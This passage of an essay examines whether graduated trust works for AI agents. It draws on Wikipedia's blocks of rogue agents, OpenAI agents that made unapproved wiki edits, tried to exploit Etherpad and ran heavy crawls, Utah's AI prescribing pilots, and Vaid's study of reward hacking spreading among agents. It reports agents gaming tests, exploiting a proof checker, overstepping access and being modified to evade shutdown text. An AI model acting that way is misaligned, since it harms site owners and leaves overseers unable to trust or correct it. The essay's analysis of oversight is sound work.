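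Jacobs said he had deployed the agent because Wikipedia lacked important material, and he thought the block was an overreaction. The agent had already given editors the full name of its supposed operator without being asked. This caused a problem because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing a user's real identity, and editors couldn't tell whether the name was right. Approved bots avoid this problem because their pages have to identify the operator's Wikipedia account, which may use a pseudonym, so editors know whom to hold responsible without knowing the person's real identity.

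Some editors also tried to stop the agent with text meant to make Claude-based agents shut down. The Wikipedian reports that this worked once and then failed, and that an editor found signs that the operator had changed the agent's code in between. The ordinary block was more dependable because it restricts the account, whatever software is behind it. Blocked users can still write on their own talk page by default, and the agent accused an editor of harassment there, so an administrator removed that right as well.

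The block could stop only this account. On 19 March editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which was less open than the first. It had added model-written text to a range of articles and ignored warnings. It stopped editing, and an administrator blocked it. Volunteers caught both accounts through their writing, so these cases are little evidence about agents whose writing doesn't stand out.

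### OpenAI's agents and the Wikimedia Foundation

Both of those agents apparently belonged to individuals. In September 2026, after Reuters reported on a German site that anyone could edit, OpenAI acknowledged that its own agents had used wiki sites as message boards and that it needed to be more open about such incidents (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, then investigated whether OpenAI's agents had been active on its sites too.

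It published its findings on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The Foundation believes that agents operated by OpenAI did three things:

- They edited its wikis without approval. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, where people can practise, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation considers these potentially malicious.
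- They tried to exploit Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, and failed.
- They made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, the database of facts that supports Wikipedia. This traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May.

The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, or that the agents had used its sites to coordinate. During the outage, half of outside queries to the Wikidata service timed out and six servers were giving out data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which cites the Foundation's incident report. It is uncertain how much of this the agents caused. The Reuters story in Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), says the agents' activity seemingly triggered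 the disruption, which is stronger than the Foundation's own wording.

OpenAI did not dispute the findings in its reply. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Reuters that the company appreciated the Foundation's "detailed findings", was working with it to analyse the activity, and would continue to share relevant information.

The Foundation noted that nobody had sought approval for the edits, though most of them might not have needed it. English Wikipedia lets operators make a very small number of test edits in a sandbox without permission, from any account. Whether these edits qualified depends on their number and on each wiki's rules. The changes to the citation tool are a clearer violation because they went beyond sandbox testing.

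The agents' heaviest activity was crawling, which fell outside the approval process. English Wikipedia requires approval for bots that take recorded actions, such as editing a page or uploading a file, but not for bots that only read pages. Its policy forbids bots from downloading large parts of Wikipedia one page at a time and directs their operators to ready-made copies of the database. However, that rule covers only the English edition, and the agents mostly crawled Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons, a collection of images and other media. No bot policy covers breaking into a tool, so the attempts on Etherpad were a matter for the security team.

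Identifying who could be punished is also harder. Administrators can block the accounts that made the edits, and the Foundation can restrict traffic it recognises. On Wikipedia, a careless bot operator risks their standing as an editor, but a company that never applied has no standing there. The Approvals Group has no authority over any operator. Any serious penalty would have to come from outside, and Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that senators from both parties had recently suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause.

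Such a penalty would depend on proving whose agents they were, and the Foundation said only that it believed it knew. It complained about how much effort the investigation and attribution had taken, and its statement came nearly five months after the outage on 13 May. Matplotlib's agent had a website and TomWikiAssist soon confessed, but in this case the Foundation's staff had to reconstruct the activity from traces on their own systems.

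OpenAI has much better records of what its agents did but has struggled to search them. Bot Mutiny reports that the company is reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity, which costs more than $500,000 a day. A charity can't run such a review itself. The Foundation asked AI companies to make their systems easy for non-profit website owners to identify, so that the owners can choose how to deal with them.

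## Whether graduated trust carries over to AI agents

To trust an agent on its record, a project has to know whose record it is, and the Wikimedia Foundation had trouble establishing even that for OpenAI's agents. Graduated trust also depends on past work predicting future work, contributors making mistakes independently, penalties hurting the contributors who receive them, and reviewers being able to see the errors. People meet these conditions only roughly and agents mostly do worse, although a project can make up some of the difference by changing what it records.

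### Whose record it is

A ten-year-old account is usually still used by the person who opened it, but an agent's operator might switch to a cheaper model overnight, and maintainers would still see the same username and the same 300 merged pull requests. An operator can also abandon an account with a bad record and run the same agent under a new name.

An agent's track record is best attached to the operator, the model version and the task together. Only the operator can be held accountable for a mistake. The model version largely determines which mistakes the agent makes, and, as with people, a good record on easy tasks is weak evidence of how the agent will do on hard ones. Wikipedia's approval process for bots already covers the operator and the task.

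If a project keeps a separate record for each model version and kind of task, an agent goes back on probation after every model update. Suppose an agent makes 400 contributions a year, spread evenly over ten kinds of task, and its operator switches to a new model version each quarter. By the end of the year, the project has 40 records of ten contributions each, which are too few to prove much.

Agents have an advantage over people here because they will repeat old work on request. A project could keep 100 past tasks with known correct outcomes, run each new version of an agent on them, and restore some of the agent's privileges if that version does well. The project would need to replace the tasks regularly, because newer models may have seen the answers in training.

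### What a clean trial proves

Suppose an agent makes no errors in *n* independent cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

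| Clean cases | Error rate could still be as high as | Faulty contributions in the next 1,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 60 |
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6 |

The agent may be much better than this, but the trial hasn't shown it. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 4.7% after 100 cases. For the ten-contribution records above, the exact formula gives a bound of about 26%.

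The cases also have to be independent, which is a strong assumption for software. Suppose a 500-case trial contains 50 kinds of task with ten nearly identical examples of each, and the agent always gets all ten of a kind right or all ten wrong. The trial then counts as only 50 independent cases, so the bound is 6%.

Projects could get longer records by pooling them. If 50 projects each check ten contributions of the same kind from the same model version, they have 500 cases. The agents' operators will have given them different instructions, so the pooled figure would describe the model better than it would describe any particular agent. Sharing this figure would do less harm than sharing a list of denounced people, since it includes no names.

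### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is running a trial of this kind with patients. An app from Nolla Health examines photographs and answers from adults with acne and can issue a first prescription without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription in advance. For the next 500, the system prescribes without prior approval, and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

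The state gives a different account. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must independently approve each prescription in the first stage, the later reviews are weekly, and the final stage requires monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. A severe adverse event sends the system back to full review, much as a failed check does in Dodge's sampling plan.

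If the first 100 prescriptions are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. At that rate, 15 of the next 500 patients would get a wrong prescription before a physician looked at it. If the first 500 are all correct, the rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 wrong prescriptions for every 10,000 patients.

In Utah, however, the system must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases, not all of them, before it can advance. If it agrees in 95 of 100 cases, its true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. Not every disagreement is an error, because two competent dermatologists might choose different creams. Nolla Health reports agreement above 96% in earlier use.

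The system must also catch every "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to refuse or call in a physician. Only patients with such a condition count toward measuring this. If 20 of 300 patients have one and the system catches all 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

The trial will probably miss rare harms. Suppose the system seriously injures one patient in 2,000. There is a 95% chance that none of the first 100 patients is injured and a 78% chance that none of the first 500 is. The trial would need about 6,000 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one injured patient. Once physicians review a tenth of cases, they would see about one injured patient for every 20,000 treated. Some injuries also appear weeks later, when the prescription itself still looks fine.

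Patients therefore rely mostly on the limits to what the system may do. It can choose only from low-risk treatments applied to the skin, and it must turn away minors, severe cases and anyone pregnant or breastfeeding. An open project faces the same difficulty with an agent that has fixed 500 typos. That record is decent evidence about how the agent will handle the next one, but almost none about whether it would publish a release that exposes every user's password.

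A change to another Utah pilot shows the value of separate records. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, and it could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Utah now requires 250 in each group of medications. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, a clean result would have left a bound of about 11% for each group. With 250 per group, the bound is 1.2%, but physicians have to review ten times as many prescriptions.

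In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the Doctronic pilot to stop. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused, on the grounds that physicians were still approving every renewal. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objected to the later stage, when human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The state's response addressed only the current stage. The design is meant to reduce review, and these trials are long enough to justify doing so for common mistakes but not for rare ones.

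### Mistakes that spread from agent to agent

Contributors who use the same model may make the same mistakes at the same time. Agents can also pick up bad habits by reading each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

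Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and let them open a file of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. The file labelled code as accepted if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

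A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file and tried other models:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced a similar gap in an earlier experiment to one sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cheat at all and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so how models rank may depend on the setting.

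Catching the cheat only partly kept other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the file had no labels, compared with 82% when the cheat was labeled as accepted.

These experiments differ from open projects in several ways. Agents on a team shared one model and worked on the same problem, while agents from different operators usually work on different issues, where a copied trick wouldn't work. No honest solution could pass the tests, which is unusual in real work. An automatic test rather than a maintainer decided what to accept. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, though agents can start cheating on their own. tbreak, a technology site, describes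 a Google DeepMind study in which one of 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures found a flaw in the proof checker. Fake solutions spread to the remaining problems within 27 minutes, while other agents audited them and complained.

The 94% therefore isn't a forecast for GitHub. The more general finding is that an agent's conduct depends on what other work it can see. A clean record from working alone is poor evidence of how an agent will behave in a project that has already merged a shortcut, so a trial should take place in the real project, where the agent can see other agents' contributions. Anderson similarly concludes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safe individual agents often don't make a safe group.

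Some of Vaid's results are more encouraging. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. In another experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Operators could therefore limit the spread of cheating by starting each task with a fresh agent.

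When an agent submits work with a serious fault, maintainers could also test whether the fault comes from its model version by giving the same task to several other agents running that version. If they make the same mistake, every agent on that version goes back to full checking. If they don't, the fault probably came from the operator's instructions, and thousands of other agents can carry on as before.

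### Who feels a penalty

Blocking a program doesn't take away anything it cares about in the way an editor cares about her standing, so the penalty has to fall on the operator. That is hard to do when the operator stays anonymous, as happened with the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer.

Utah makes sure that someone has something to lose if the AI causes harm. Each prescription goes out under a named physician's licence. The company must carry insurance that covers the AI or show that it can pay claims itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. Any change to the approved proposal needs everyone's written consent, so if the proposal specifies a model, the company can't quietly replace it.

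An open project can hold operators responsible for their agents' conduct by making a block on an agent also stop its operator from contributing. It can't ask for malpractice insurance from someone whose agent fixes typing errors. The shared block would work on people with a long record at the project but do little to deter a stranger with a new account.

Deterrence matters less if the operator fixes the agent after a failure. Correcting an agent's instructions changes every copy at once, whereas explaining a mistake to a newcomer teaches only one person. With such fixes, graduated trust can work much as it did on Dodge's production line.

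### Errors that look right

As Anthropic has pointed out, institutions designed for people rest on the assumption that human-speed oversight is enough. The company has some of the best data on how that oversight changes as people get used to an agent, because it can see how they use its coding tool, Claude Code.

At the start of 2026, Claude Code required users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the data don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments,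 and those who reached 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

Later evidence suggests that approving every step provided little protection. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests. The company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

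Anthropic was about to make that check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a practice environment, where they had little to lose. Pull request reviewers probably take more care. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, so people seem to pay more attention when they have fewer and larger decisions to make.

Poor reviewing also weakens the evidence from a trial. If reviewers notice a share *s* of errors, a clean run of *n* cases gives an upper bound of about 3/(*ns*) on the error rate. After 100 clean checks, that bound is about 22% if reviewers notice 13.6% of errors and 3.4% if they notice 89%.

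This is a good argument for letting software do the first check. Willison accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but notes that the automated check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent might also overlook the same faults. In Vaid's experiment, the reviewer ran on the model that had written the cheats and still rejected 171 of 172. But those cheats were fairly blatant, and a subtle design error might be harder for both the agent and the reviewer to notice.

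### Identifiers and levels of autonomy

To tie a record to an agent's operator, version and task, a project must be able to identify all three. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, with information such as the incidents it has been involved in. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), identifiers could let a site act against the particular agent causing trouble, help investigators trace an incident to its source, and let anyone ask for proof of an agent's certification before dealing with it. Network addresses can't reliably do this, because they may not identify a particular agent.

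Open projects would need more than an identifier for each copy of a coding agent. A copy may exist for only one task, so projects would have to combine the records of all copies with the same operator and version.

A site that deals only with agents can require identifiers. This is harder for sites that also deal with people and ordinary software, as "Infrastructure for AI Agents" concedes, and most open projects are in this group. An agent can avoid identifying itself by posing as a person. Projects could partly address this by rewarding identification, for example by allowing identified agents more open pull requests and treating everyone else as a newcomer.

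Staged autonomy concerns how much the agent does without its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. It uses "operator" more narrowly than usual, to mean a user who directs every action. The table gives illustrative examples from software work.

| User's role | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Acts only on command | Changes the line it is told to change |
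| Collaborator | Plans and works with the user | Writes the tests while the user writes the fix |
| Consultant | Leads, but asks for advice and preferences | Asks which of two designs the user wants |
| Approver | Asks only in specified risky situations | Asks before opening a pull request |
| Observer | Acts alone while the user watches | Opens the pull request itself |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a choice developers make separately from its capability, so a very capable agent can still have to ask before acting. They suggest certificates stating an agent's autonomy level. At least one later risk classification scheme, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), has adopted the levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

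A certificate would give maintainers an idea of how much human attention a contribution had received, though it couldn't guarantee that attention. An agent certified at the approver level asks its user before opening a pull request, but if the user approves 97% of requests out of habit, the maintainer receives work that is close to unsupervised.

### Privacy, exclusion and control

To trace an agent to its operator, a project has to record who the operator is. "IDs for AI Systems" suggests that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only when the stakes are high, such as when a company's AI deals with critical infrastructure. "Infrastructure for AI Agents" warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target agents and the people behind them. An identifier with a better record would be more useful to a thief. A project could reduce the risk to operators by letting them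 use pseudonyms, as Wikipedia does for bots.

Certification could also shut out people with little money. Suppose a certificate requires 500 supervised cases for each model version and task, and each case takes 15 minutes to check, for a total of 125 hours. A company with a million users can easily pay for that time, but a student running a freely available model on her own computer can't, even if her agent is just as good.

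Whoever issues the identifiers would have a lot of power over who may contribute. A large code host or AI company could make its own agents easier to certify than its competitors'. Anthropic already sells the agent, supplies the automated check and publishes the tests comparing that check with a rival's. Outside firms ran some of those tests, which helps, but an open project may not want its admissions to depend on a supplier.

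*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a decentralised system instead. Each site identifies an agent by a set of attributes, only some of which the agent usually discloses. Its identities on different sites can be combined into an overall profile. No single company would control admission, but combining identities across sites brings back the privacy problem that Friedman and Resnick described for people. Douceur's result still applies too, so one operator can create as many identities as they like unless someone certifies that two identities have different operators. A project that rejects a central issuer has to decide for itself whose certificates to believe, which adds work for the same few maintainers.
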